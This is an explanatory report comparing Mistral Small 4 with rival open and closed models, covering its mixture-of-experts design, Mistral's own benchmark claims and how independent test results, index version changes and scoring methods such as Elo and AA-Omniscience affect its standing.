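# How Mistral Small 4 performs in independent tests and reviews against rival small models

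## What is Mistral Small 4, and what did Mistral say it could do?

Mistral Small 4 is a language model that the French company Mistral AI released on 16 March 2026. It takes text and images as input and writes text, and Mistral presents it as one model for chat, step-by-step reasoning, coding and reading documents. Under its Apache 2.0 licence, anyone may download the model, run it on their own machines, modify it and use it commercially. Models released on such terms have "open weights"; the weights, or parameters, are the numbers set inside the network during training. Mistral also calls the model "open source", which is a looser use of that term. The copy of the model card in NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* (2026) lists the training data as undisclosed, so outsiders could not rebuild the model.

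Mistral AI's release post, *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026), describes the model as a merger of Magistral (its reasoning line), Pixtral (images) and Devstral (coding agents, meaning programs in which a model edits files and runs commands over many steps). Previously, a customer who wanted all of these abilities needed several Mistral models. In Mistral's numbering, Small 4 succeeds Mistral Small 3.2, a chat model with 24 billion parameters from June 2025. Small 4 can take in 262,144 tokens (pieces of text that are often shorter than a word) at once, listed on the product pages as a "256k context window". That is roughly two novels, and twice the limit of Small 3.2.

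### Why "small" is ambiguous

Small 4 has 119 billion parameters in total, about five times as many as its predecessor. Because it is a mixture-of-experts model, it uses only about 6.5 billion of them to process each token.

A language model is a stack of layers. Small 4 has 36, according to Mishra (2026), in *Mistral Small 4*, a guide for the website Analytics Vidhya. A conventional model uses all the parameters in every layer to process each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, most of each layer consists of parallel sub-networks called experts, and a small router selects which ones process each token. Small 4 has 128 experts and uses four per token. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b uses the same two numbers, and OpenAI explains the routing in its model card. The router applies a linear map to the token's current internal representation to score each expert, and the four with the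 highest scores process the token. The layer then sums their outputs, weighted by the softmax of the scores (a function that turns any set of scores into positive shares summing to 1). Small 4 also has one additional expert that processes every token, according to *mistralai/Mistral-Small-4-119B-2603*, a setup guide from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models.

The router makes this choice for each token, although some accounts say it does so once per question. The amount of computation depends on the active parameters, which are about 5.5% of the total, so the model needs little computation for its size. But all 119 billion parameters have to stay loaded in memory, because the next token may need any of the 128 experts. Mistral's standard version uses one byte per parameter, so they fill about 119 GB. A single NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre chip, holds 80 GB, as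 the testing company Artificial Analysis pointed out in a launch summary that OKX reposted. Mistral also offers a compressed version, mostly at four bits per parameter, and Marie (2026), in *The Fastest and Cheapest 120B LLM?*, puts its size at 70.8 GB. Mistral AI warns users to expect weaker performance from this version on long inputs.

Published counts of the active parameters differ slightly. The release post gives 6 billion, or 8 billion including the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back. The model card, Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B*, gives 6.5 billion, as do Artificial Analysis and Marie.

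The software developer Simon Willison called the model a big release "despite the name" in *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026), published the day it came out. Artificial Analysis' *Magistral Small 1.2* defines small open models as those with 4 to 40 billion parameters and medium ones as those with 40 to 150 billion. Artificial Analysis' *中規模オープンウェイトAIモデルの比較(40B~150B)*, a Japanese-language table of medium-sized open models, includes both Small 4 and Mistral Medium 3.5, which has 128 billion parameters, so Mistral's own names are not much of a guide to size. "Small" fits the model's computation per token and its size relative to Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, but not the memory needed to run it.

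### Two modes in one model

Each request to Small 4 can include a `reasoning_effort` setting. At "none", the model answers immediately. At "high", it first writes out intermediate steps, sometimes many thousands of characters long. According to vLLM, any other value produces an error. Mistral compares "none" to the chat style of Small 3.2 and "high" to Magistral models in the length of their answers. It also recommends a different sampling temperature for each setting, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. The recommended temperature is 0.7 for "high" and anything from 0 to 0.7 for "none".

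Mistral Small 4's two modes, with and without reasoning, score almost like separate models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions written by experts, Artificial Analysis measured 76.9% with reasoning and 57.1% without it. Design for Online's *Mistral* republishes the first result, and Dataconomy's *Mistral Small 4 (Non-reasoning)* gives the second but omits the decimal point. A table that lists one GPQA score for "Mistral Small 4" without naming the mode could therefore be off by almost twenty points for a reader interested in the other mode.

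The reasoning mode is also easy to overlook in early hands-on reviews. Willison tried the model through Mistral's paid service on release day, but couldn't find instructions for setting the reasoning effort in the documentation, which Mistral expanded a week later. The model probably wasn't using reasoning when it produced his badly mangled drawing of a pelican on a bicycle.

### Mistral's release figures

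Mistral published five charts with the release, along with a few sentences about them. It ran the tests itself. Two charts compare Small 4 with other Mistral models. The other three compare it with other companies' models, one chart each for AA-LCR (Artificial Analysis's test of reasoning over long documents), LiveCodeBench (programming problems) and AIME 2025 (an American mathematics competition for school students).

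Mistral AI claims that Small 4 with reasoning matches or beats gpt-oss-120b on all three tests while writing much less. On AA-LCR, it reports a score of 0.72 with an average output of 1.6K characters, and says that models from Alibaba's Qwen family need 5.8K to 6.1K characters, 3.5 to 4 times as much, for a comparable score. On LiveCodeBench, it claims a higher score than gpt-oss-120b with 20% less output. Mistral also says that Small 4 completes a request in 40% less time than Mistral Small 3 and handles three times as many requests per second. These two figures come from different setups, one tuned for quick single answers and the other for volume, so a buyer should not expect both at once.

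Mistral published most of the remaining values only in charts, as images. Mishra describes the charts one by one and gives the values as numbers. *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B vs Mistral Small 4* (2026), a page on the benchmark-score site LLM Stats, also lists them as numbers. LLM Stats does not state its sources, but most of its numbers are within a point of Mishra's.

| Test | What it measures | Mishra | LLM Stats |
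|---|---|---|---|
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 72 | 71.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 64 | 63.6 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 93 | 83.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Expert-written science questions | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions across academic subjects | 78 | 78.0 |
| MMMU-Pro | Questions that require understanding an image | 60 | not listed |
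| IFBench | Following precise instructions | not listed | 48.0 |

The AIME row stands out because its two scores differ by nine points, too much for rounding to explain. AIME appears in one chart against outside rivals and another against Mistral's own reasoning models, so the two pages may have used different charts with different settings. Mistral's text does not confirm this, and neither score is safe to quote alone.

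Mistral's chart shows Small 4 narrowly ahead of gpt-oss-120b on LiveCodeBench, 64 to 63 in Mishra's reading. The same chart shows several rivals ahead of Small 4. VentureBeat names Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3-Next 80B and Claude Haiku (Anthropic's small closed model), and Marie also notes that Mistral's model card puts Small 4 below Qwen3.5 122B on this test. Mistral's written claim mentions only gpt-oss-120b.

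Mishra's review mixes up the two modes when it compares output lengths on that chart. VentureBeat reports 18.7K characters for Small 4 with reasoning, 2.1K without it, and 23.6K for gpt-oss-120b. With reasoning, Small 4's output is therefore 21% shorter than gpt-oss-120b's, which matches Mistral's claim. Mishra, however, pairs the score of 64, achieved with reasoning, with the 2.1K characters produced without it, and concludes that Small 4 writes code more than ten times as concisely as gpt-oss-120b. Mishra makes the same mistake with AA-LCR, crediting the model with a score of 72 in only 200 characters, while Mistral gives 1.6K characters for that score. Small 4 may well be terse, but Mistral's charts don't support a tenfold saving at equal quality.

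The comparisons with Mistral's own models are less clear. VentureBeat reported that Small 4 comes close to Mistral Medium 3.1 and Mistral Large 3, especially on MMLU-Pro. According to The Decoder's *Mistral's new Small 4 model punches above its weight*, Small 4 with reasoning on roughly matches or beats Magistral Medium 1.2 and Magistral Small 1.2, in a chart covering AA-LCR, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench and Collie, a test of writing under constraints. Mishra writes that Small 4's 71.2 on GPQA Diamond is the highest score among the Mistral models. But VentureBeat reported in September 2025 that Mistral's own figure for Magistral Medium 1.2 was 76.26%. The 71.2 most likely comes from a chart of models without reasoning, though neither Mishra nor LLM Stats names the mode. If so, it is fourteen points higher than what Artificial Analysis measured in that mode.

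### Independent tests and how to read them

An independent test is run by someone other than the model's maker, and its scores can differ widely from the maker's. Artificial Analysis, which designed the AA-LCR test, measured 44.7% for Small 4 with reasoning, according to Design for Online, while Mistral had published 0.72 (72%). Such a gap need not mean bad faith, because testers choose their own prompts, output length limits, number of attempts and marking method, and each choice can change a score. In an independent test, though, the same tester normally makes these choices for every model compared, and has no product of its own in the comparison.

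Many reviews fall outside this definition even though Mistral didn't write them. For example, Emelia's *Mistral Small 4* has a table headed "Official and Community Results" and says that early benchmarks confirm the model's standing. But its scores for Small 4, 71.2% on GPQA Diamond and 78.0% on MMLU-Pro, match those on Mistral's charts, and its remarks on output length repeat the release post. Reviews that repeat Mistral's figures add no independent evidence, however many there are.

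Some independent results take the form of an Elo score instead of a percentage. Artificial Analysis uses one for GDPval-AA, its test of office work such as producing documents and spreadsheets, where no answer key exists. The method comes from chess. Testers compare the outputs of two models on the same task, record which is better, and fit a rating to each model from many such comparisons. If d is a model's rating minus its rival's, then

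expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Suppose model A has a rating of 1,100 and model B has 1,000. Then d is 100, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, and A should win 1/1.56, or about 64%, of their comparisons. Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives about 91%. Only the difference between ratings affects the prediction, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would change no prediction, and saying that one model has "double" the Elo of another is meaningless.

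Testers and reviewers have compared Small 4 with three groups of rivals. Open models of similar total size need comparable hardware: gpt-oss-120b (117 billion parameters, 5.1 billion active), Alibaba's Qwen3.5 122B (10 billion active) and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super (120 billion, 12 billion active). Smaller open models, such as Google's Gemma 3 27B and Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, need a fraction of the memory. Cheap closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku, are available only as a paid online service, so their size doesn't matter to customers. The fairest comparison depends on the buyer. Someone running Small 4 on their own server has to account for all 119 billion parameters, while someone paying Mistral by the token can ignore them and compare price, speed and quality.

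## How does it score overall against other open models?

The broadest independent comparison of Mistral Small 4 with its rivals is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines about ten tests into one score. In March 2026, Small 4 scored 27 in reasoning mode, far above Mistral's previous small model but below the three open rivals of similar total size and several models a quarter of its size. By November 2026, its published score was 4. The model hadn't changed, but Artificial Analysis had replaced or revised all ten tests, and the rival models' scores dropped as well.

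### How Artificial Analysis builds the index

The index is a weighted average. If a model scores s₁, s₂ and so on (from 0 to 100) on the tests, and the weights w₁, w₂ and so on sum to 1, then

index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ.

Version 4.0, in use from January to June 2026, had ten tests in four categories. Each category made up a quarter of the total.

| Category | Tests in version 4.0 |
|---|---|
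| Agents | GDPval-AA (office work); τ²-Bench Telecom (helping a simulated customer with phone problems) |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench Hard (tasks on a computer's command line); SciCode (scientific programming) |
| General | AA-Omniscience (factual recall and made-up answers); AA-LCR (long documents); IFBench (following precise instructions) |
| Scientific reasoning | Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions); GPQA Diamond (science questions); CritPt (physics) |

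Tests within a category could carry different weights. Dataconomy's *Mistral Small 4 (Reasoning)* (2026), which republishes Artificial Analysis's data, gives the model 17.4% on Terminal-Bench Hard, 38% on SciCode and 24.3 for coding overall. These scores fit if Terminal-Bench Hard counts twice as much as SciCode, since (2 × 17.4 + 38) / 3 = 24.3. Coding therefore contributed about 6 of Small 4's 27 points.

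Artificial Analysis has to convert Elo scores before using them in its index. For its current test of office work, it subtracts 500 from the Elo score and divides by 2,000, so 1,500 counts as 50% and anything at or below 500 counts as zero. It also freezes a model's Elo score when the model enters the index, so that the score doesn't drift as new competitors join the pairwise comparisons.

Artificial Analysis runs all the tests itself, with the same prompts and marking for every model. The prompts contain instructions but no worked examples. The temperature is 0 for non-reasoning models and 0.6 for reasoning models, unless the maker recommends another value, as Mistral does with 0.7. Non-reasoning models can write up to 16,384 tokens per answer, and reasoning models can write as many as their makers allow. Most tests count only the first answer to a question, but Artificial Analysis repeats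 many of these tests three or five times and averages the results. If a request fails for technical reasons, Artificial Analysis retries it up to 30 times.

These rules make models' scores comparable, provided that the scores come from the same version of the index. The weights still reflect Artificial Analysis's own judgement of what matters, and the tests are mostly in English and mostly text. A company that wants to summarise French contracts, for example, learns only a little from a score that also includes physics problems and command-line work.

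### The scores at launch

According to Artificial Analysis's launch summary, reposted by OKX, Small 4 scored 27 in reasoning mode, where it writes out its reasoning before answering, and 19 in non-reasoning mode, where it answers at once. Its predecessor, Mistral Small 3.2, scored 15. Dataconomy's pages give matching scores to one decimal place, with 26.9 and 18.6 for Small 4's two modes and 15.1 for the predecessor in *Mistral Small 3.2* (2026).

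Small 4 did well against Mistral's own models. It beat Mistral Large 3 (23), which has more than five times as many parameters, and matched Magistral Medium 1.2 (27), a reasoning model that Mistral sells only as a service. It did worse against other companies' open models. In reasoning mode, gpt-oss-120b scored 33, Nemotron 3 Super 36 and Qwen3.5 122B 42.

Mistral claims that Small 4 matches or beats gpt-oss-120b on three tests. Only one of them, AA-LCR, is among the ten in the Artificial Analysis index. Artificial Analysis dropped the other two, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025, in January, two months before Small 4 came out. Mistral's claim could in principle be true even though Small 4 trails gpt-oss-120b by 6 points on the index.

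Small 4 compares even less well with smaller models. On 13 April 2026, four weeks after Small 4's release, Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reported scores for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 4 families. The index was still at version 4.0, so these scores can be compared with the launch figures.

| Model, in reasoning mode | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Index, version 4.0 |
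|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B | 122 | 10 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 27 | 27 | 42 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 | 31 | 39 |
| Qwen3.5 35B A3B | 35 | 3 | 37 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 | 12 | 36 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 | 5.1 | 33 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 26 | 4 | 31 |
| **Mistral Small 4** | **119** | **6.5** | **27** |

Some models with fewer total or active parameters scored higher than Small 4. Qwen3.5 27B beat it by 15 points with less than a quarter of its total parameters. That model and Gemma 4 31B each fit on a single 80 GB chip at two bytes per parameter, while Small 4 does not fit even at one. Qwen3.5 35B A3B beat it by 10 points with less than half as many active parameters, and gpt-oss-120b also scored higher with fewer active parameters.

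Two smaller models scored higher without reasoning than Small 4 did with it. Qwen3.5 27B scored 37 and Gemma 4 31B scored 32, compared with 27 for Small 4. Small 4 did beat some other smaller models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (about 24) and Google's Gemma 3 (10), but Gemma 3 was already a year old.

Small 4 does seem to have benefited from its size. It made up fewer answers than the small Qwen and Gemma models on AA-Omniscience, and Artificial Analysis notes that recall of facts tends to improve with total parameters. But Small 4's overall score of 27 already includes that advantage, because AA-Omniscience is one of the ten tests.

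Vals AI, another testing company, reached a similar verdict with its own tests. Its *Mistral Small 4* gives the model 29.07% on the Vals Index (with a margin of 1.60 points) at "high" reasoning effort, and appears to rank it 34th of 35 models. The score is close to the 27 on the other index only by coincidence, since the two indexes contain different tests.

Some sites give Small 4's score as 28. Design for Online listed 27.8 in May 2026, with the coding score unchanged at 24.3. The extra point probably came from the GDPval-AA ratings inside the index, which Artificial Analysis updated while version 4.0 was in use, after fixing a problem with rare software failures.

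### Why the score fell from 27 to 4

Artificial Analysis changed the index several times between June and November 2026. The table shows the tests added and removed, and Small 4's score in reasoning mode where Artificial Analysis published one.

| Version | In use in 2026 | Tests out | Tests in | Small 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January to June | – | The ten tests above | 27 |
| 4.1 | June to September | IFBench, GDPval-AA, Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom | GDPval-AA v2, Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | 20 |
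| 4.2 | September | GPQA Diamond | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | – |
| 4.3 to 4.3.2 | September to October | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA | 11 |
| 5.0 and 5.0.1 | From 27 October | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, a hard subset of CritPt v2 | 4 |

Version 5.0 also included a revised AA-Omniscience, which left out questions that had become too easy or were public. After this change, none of the ten tests behind the score of 27 remained in its original form.

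Artificial Analysis changed its tests mainly because the old ones no longer separated the best models. It dropped IFBench for this reason in version 4.1, announced on 16 June, and gave more weight to agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps with tools to finish a piece of work (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It dropped GPQA Diamond in September for the same reason (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The company also wanted more tests with secret questions or answers, which developers cannot tune their models to. These tests made up 20% of the weight in version 4.1, 40% in 4.2, 45% in 4.3 and 60% in 5.0.

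Harder tests lowered nearly every model's score at first. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), dated 7 June, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at 61.4, MiniMax M3 at 54.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 51.5. Nine days later, on version 4.1, the same models scored 56, 44 and 44. Scores had also fallen in January, when VentureBeat reported that the top models scored 50 or below on the new version 4.0. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to better grading models for three tests, which raised scores a little and left the rankings mostly unchanged.

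Small 4 lost a larger share of its score than the leaders because more of its score came from tests that were later removed. GPQA Diamond had a published weight of 6% in version 4.1, so Small 4's score of 76.9% contributed about 4.6 points (0.06 × 76.9), nearly a quarter of its total of 20. Version 4.2 dropped the test. In version 4.3, SciCode had a weight of 10% and AA-LCR 5%. At Small 4's April scores of 38% and 44.7%, they would have contributed 3.8 and 2.2 points, together more than half of its total of 11. Version 5.0 removed both tests, which accounts for most of the last drop, from 11 to 4. The SciCode and AA-LCR estimates are rough because Artificial Analysis had changed how it marked both tests by then.

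Small 4 did poorly on the new tests. Its total of 4 means that it earned, on average, 4% of the available credit. Many of these tests give no credit for a good attempt that fails at one point. In FrontierCode 2.0, a model changes the code of a real open-source project, and the result scores zero if it fails any check that would block the change. In GDP.pdf, a model answers questions about long professional documents and gets credit for a task only if the answer meets every criterion.

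OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, however, scored higher on version 5.0 than on version 4.3, rising from 53 (Artificial Analysis) to 57 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The version 5.0 announcement also reports a 12-point gap between the best closed model and the best open one, up from 3 on the previous version. The new index spreads out the top models and squeezes those at the bottom into a few points, so it suits readers choosing between the most expensive models but distinguishes small open models less well than the previous version did.

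### Did the rivals fall too?

They did, and by similar proportions. Artificial Analysis' Spanish-language table of medium-sized open models, *Comparación de modelos de IA medianos con pesos abiertos (40B-150B)*, has the scores for version 4.1, and its German-language table, *Vergleich mittelgroßer KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (40B-150B)*, has those for version 4.3.2.

| Model, in reasoning mode | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Version 4.3.2 |
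|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B | 42 | 32 | 16 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 36 | 25 | not listed |
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | 24 | 12 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 27 | 20 | 11 |

The four models rank in the same order wherever they all have scores, with Small 4 last. Its gap to gpt-oss-120b shrank from 6 points to 1, mostly because scores fell overall. Small 4 had 82% of gpt-oss-120b's score in March, 83% on version 4.1 and 92% on version 4.3.2. But the version 4.3.2 scores are so low that rounding to whole numbers affects the ratio. The true ratio could be anywhere from 84% to 100%, so there is no good evidence that Small 4 caught up.

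HyperNova 60B, which Multiverse Computing made from gpt-oss-120b at about half the size, went from 2 points behind Small 4 on version 4.1 to 1 point ahead on version 4.3.2. K2 Think V2 and LongCat Flash Lite went from 3 points behind Small 4 to level with it. Oddly, Qwen3.5 122B scored higher without reasoning (18) than with it (16) on version 4.3.2, though its score without reasoning had been 4 points lower on version 4.1. Artificial Analysis publishes estimates for some models until it has tested them fully, so some small differences in these tables may not have been measured. For example, Small 4 scores 11 with reasoning and 9 without, and the 9 is an estimate.

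Comparing scores from different versions of the index can be badly misleading. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which is about the same size as Small 4, scored 26 in October 2026, while Small 4 scored 11 on the same version. Using Small 4's launch score of 27, from a different version, would make the two models look about equal. For this reason, Raschka (2026), who keeps an online gallery of language-model designs, records the index version and date with each score and leaves the field empty if a model has no score on the current version.

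### Where it stands among open models of 40 to 150 billion parameters

Small 4 was seventh of the twelve models in the table for version 4.1 and tied for last place in the table for version 4.3.2. Even so, Artificial Analysis' *Mistral Small 4 (Reasoning)*, a page from when Small 4 scored 11, rates it well above average among comparable open models, whose median score was 8. Every model in the table of twelve scored at least 11, so that table must have shown only the higher-scoring models of this kind.

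Small 4 fell mainly because better models arrived. Four newcomers led the table for version 4.3.2: Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (26), two versions of InclusionAI's Ling-3.0-flash (25 and 23) and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt (21). Each scored at least nearly twice as high as Small 4. The Ling models are the most direct comparison, with 124 billion total parameters and 5.1 to 5.5 billion active, against 119 billion and 6.5 billion for Small 4. Mistral's Medium 3.5, with 128 billion parameters, scored 14.

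On version 5.0, Artificial Analysis rates Small 4 "below average" for its class, down from "well above average", but its score is less than one point below the median and both round to 4. The median may also cover a different set of models, because Artificial Analysis has not scored every older model on the new version. Only 15 of the 110 models in Raschka's gallery had a version 5.0 score on 2 November, and Artificial Analysis' *Mistral Small 4 vs Qwen3.5 397B A17B* has none for the Qwen model or for Small 4 in non-reasoning mode. If the retested models are mostly recent, Small 4 is now being compared with stronger models.

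Artificial Analysis launched a second measure, the Progress Index, alongside version 5.0 to track models over time on one continuous scale. It uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability together. Unlike the Intelligence Index, it can place models that were run on different tests on the same scale.

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Medium Open Source AI Models (40B-150B)* ranked twelve models by this measure. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL led with 284. Of the rivals from March, Qwen3.5 122B was fifth with 261, and gpt-oss-120b was eighth with 240. The lowest score on the list was 221, and Small 4 was not on it. Unless Artificial Analysis has yet to calculate its score, Small 4 now ranks thirteenth or lower among open models of its size.

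## How well does it reason, and how reliable are its answers?

With reasoning switched on, Mistral Small 4 answers difficult science questions about as well as gpt-oss-120b, but it falls well behind that model on harder academic questions and on following precise instructions. When it has to recall facts, it gives more wrong answers than right ones, though by a smaller margin than its three open rivals of similar size. Mistral published a score of 72% on a long-document test, but the test's maker measured 44.7%.

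### Scores with and without reasoning

Artificial Analysis ran four tests of reasoning and instruction-following on both modes of Small 4 in spring 2026. The scores for gpt-oss-120b are also from Artificial Analysis, as listed on *OpenAI*, Design for Online's page about that model. The page's index score of 33.3 matches the one Artificial Analysis gave for the model's high reasoning setting.

| Test | Small 4, reasoning | Small 4, non-reasoning | gpt-oss-120b, reasoning |
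|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 76.9% | 57.1% | 78.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.5% | 3.7% | 18.5% |
| IFBench | 48.2% | 32.8% | 69.0% |
| AA-LCR | 44.7% | 21.3% | 50.7% |

Dataconomy reports Small 4's scores on Humanity's Last Exam as 95% with reasoning and 37% without. These look like real scores, but they are missing decimal points, as are its GPQA Diamond figures. Design for Online gives the score with reasoning as 9.5%. The score without reasoning should then be 3.7%, since 37% would mean that Small 4 did about four times as well without reasoning as with it.

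GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They come from a larger set of 448, on which experts with PhDs scored 65% and skilled non-experts 34%, even with access to the web, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1*, a page that also describes its other tests. Each question has four options, so random guessing earns 25%. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, a score of s means that it knows

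(s − 0.25) / 0.75

of the answers. By this estimate, Small 4 knows about 69% of them with reasoning and 43% without, a wider gap than the raw scores suggest. Its deficit to gpt-oss-120b is 1.3 points, or between two and three questions, which is too little to rank the two models.

Humanity's Last Exam is much harder. The version used here has 2,158 text-only questions in mathematics, the humanities and the natural sciences, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The exam's creators picked questions partly by testing them on leading models of 2024, such as GPT-4o and o1. Most answers are free text, and a second language model compares them with the official answer. Small 4 got about 205 questions right with reasoning and about 80 without, while gpt-oss-120b got about 400. With so many questions, chance cannot account for a difference of that size. The two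 models perform equally well on graduate-level science, but gpt-oss-120b does much better on questions near the limit of what experts know.

The widest gap is on IFBench. Each of its 294 prompts includes a requirement that a program can check, such as a set number of words or a particular format. Small 4 complied with 48.2% of them, almost 21 percentage points less than gpt-oss-120b. Stray formatting is unlikely to be the cause, because Artificial Analysis uses lenient marking that also checks versions of each answer with the first and last lines and asterisks removed. The result matters to anyone feeding the model's output into other software, where a correct answer in the wrong format can be as useless as a wrong answer.

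Compared with Mistral's older small models, Small 4 improved most on science questions. Mistral Small 3, a chat model from January 2025, scored 46.2% on GPQA Diamond (science questions), 4.1% on Humanity's Last Exam and 26.4% on IFBench (instruction following), according to Design for Online. Without reasoning, Small 4 scored 11 points higher on GPQA Diamond and 6 points higher on IFBench, but no higher on Humanity's Last Exam. Its reasoning mode is more comparable to Magistral Small 1, Mistral's first small reasoning model, which scored 64.1% on GPQA Diamond and 7.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, according to Design for Online's *Magistral Small 1* (2026). With reasoning, Small 4 beat those scores by 13 and 2 points.

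### The disputed score on long documents

AA-LCR gives a model a set of documents totalling about 100,000 tokens and a question whose answer it has to work out from several of them. Typical tasks include comparing financial figures across company reports and tracing a party through legal papers. Artificial Analysis (2025) built the test with more than a dozen undergraduates, who wrote and checked 100 questions on 30 document sets, with 63 of the questions on company documents. Individual human testers typically got 40 to 60% right on the first attempt, but each question in the final set was answered correctly by at least one tester.

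Small 4 therefore scores within the human range with reasoning (44.7%) but far below it without (21.3%). Mistral's figure of 72% would put it above OpenAI's o3, which had the best score (69%) when the test launched in August 2025. LLM Stats' *AA-LCR* lists Mistral's result as 71.2% and so ranks Small 4 first of 13 models, ahead of Moonshot AI's trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 (70.0%) and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 397B (68.7%). That ranking is hard to reconcile with the independent results for Small 4, which trails much smaller Qwen models on the Intelligence Index. The page also wrongly expands the test's name as "Agent Arena Long Context Reasoning".

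Only one of the two set-ups is well documented.

| | Independent run | Mistral's run |
|---|---|---|
| Score with reasoning | 44.7% | 72% |
| Version of the test | Original | Unknown, but the corrected version came out six months later |
| Marker | Qwen3 235B, without reasoning | Unknown |
| Output limit | The maximum that Mistral allows | Unknown; outputs averaged 1.6K characters |
| Temperature | 0.7, if the tester followed its usual rule | Unknown |
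| Attempts per question | Probably three | Unknown |
| Access to the model | Mistral's own online service | Unknown |

The figure of three attempts per question is inferred from the scores. With one attempt at each of the 100 questions, every score would be a whole-number percentage, but 44.7%, 21.3% and 50.7% fit 134, 64 and 152 right answers out of 300.

Errors in the answer key can explain at most part of the gap. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of the test, which corrected the official answers to 16 questions, clarified the instructions and used a new marker. Even if Small 4 had answered all 16 questions correctly in every attempt and lost the credit each time, correcting the key would raise its score only to 60.7%, 11 points short of Mistral's figure. For these errors to explain any of the gap, Mistral would also have had to find them half a year earlier.

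The output limit doesn't explain the gap either. At roughly four characters per token, 1.6K characters is about 400 tokens, and Artificial Analysis allows even non-reasoning models 16,384. We can also rule out a badly configured outside host, because only Mistral's own service offered the model at launch, according to information OKX reposted. The 27-point gap is too large to be chance, since the standard error for a score near 45% on 100 questions, with one attempt each, is about 5 points.

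A more generous marker could account for part of the gap. Under the standard marking prompt, which Artificial Analysis (2025) published with the questions, the marking model checks only whether the candidate's answer is consistent with the official one, so different models may well mark borderline answers differently. But other published scores for gpt-oss-120b suggest that such choices usually change results by much less than this gap. In January 2026, Wizwand's *Long Context Reasoning on AA-LCR*, which collects scores from research papers, listed 48.3% and 45% for that model, both within 6 points of the 50.7% that Artificial Analysis measured.

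Makers' figures don't always differ this much from independent ones. OpenAI reported 80.1% for gpt-oss-120b on GPQA Diamond, about 2 points above the independent score. Even Mistral's own IFBench figure for Small 4, which LLM Stats lists as 48.0%, almost equals the independent 48.2%, assuming Mistral's figure is for the reasoning mode.

The remaining possible explanations are a different prompt, a much more lenient marker, a selection of the best attempts, or a copy of the model that differs from the public one. Mistral AI documents none of these in its release post, and its model card, *Mistral-Small-4-119B-2603*, repeats the 0.72 claim in nearly the same words. By contrast, Vals AI lists the reasoning effort, temperature and output limit next to its results for Small 4. An outsider could settle the matter, since the model's weights, the test questions and the marking prompt are all public.

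Until someone does, 44.7% is the better number for comparing Small 4 with other models, because Artificial Analysis tested the rivals in the same way. Mistral's other claim about this test, that Small 4 matches or beats gpt-oss-120b, is less clearly wrong. Small 4 scored 6 points lower in the independent results, but the test has only 100 questions, so the difference could be luck. Neither model is near the top any more. Artificial Analysis now ranks Kimi K3 first with 88.7%, though that score comes from the corrected version of the test and is not directly comparable with the older ones.

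### Wrong answers and abstentions

AA-Omniscience tests what a model knows without documents or web access, and whether it admits what it doesn't know. The version in use in March 2026 had 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software engineering. A marking model sorts the answers into correct, incorrect, partial and not attempted. Correct answers gain points, incorrect ones lose them, and abstentions count as zero. In simplified form, leaving partial answers aside:

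score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions.

The scale runs from −100, for a model that gets everything wrong, to 100. In the launch summary that OKX reposted, Small 4 has the best score of the four open models of similar size.

| Model | AA-Omniscience score | Excess of wrong over right answers, out of 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | −30 | 1,800 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | −40 | 2,400 |
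| Nemotron 3 Super | −42 | 2,520 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −50 | 3,000 |

All four models gave more wrong answers than right ones, so Small 4's score of −30 is good only relative to the others. Its excess of wrong answers over right ones was 600 smaller than Qwen3.5 122B's and 1,200 smaller than that of gpt-oss-120b, although gpt-oss-120b beats it on all four tests in the first table. The summary gives the reasoning settings for the three rivals but doesn't say which mode Small 4 used.

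The scoring favors a model that declines questions it would probably get wrong. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns it p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average and declining earns 0, so it should answer only when p is above one half. A model that declined every question would score 0 and beat all four models in the table, but it would be useless, so the score is best read together with accuracy. Artificial Analysis's current index counts accuracy and avoiding made-up answers separately and gives accuracy twice the weight, so a model that always declined would earn only a third of the credit.

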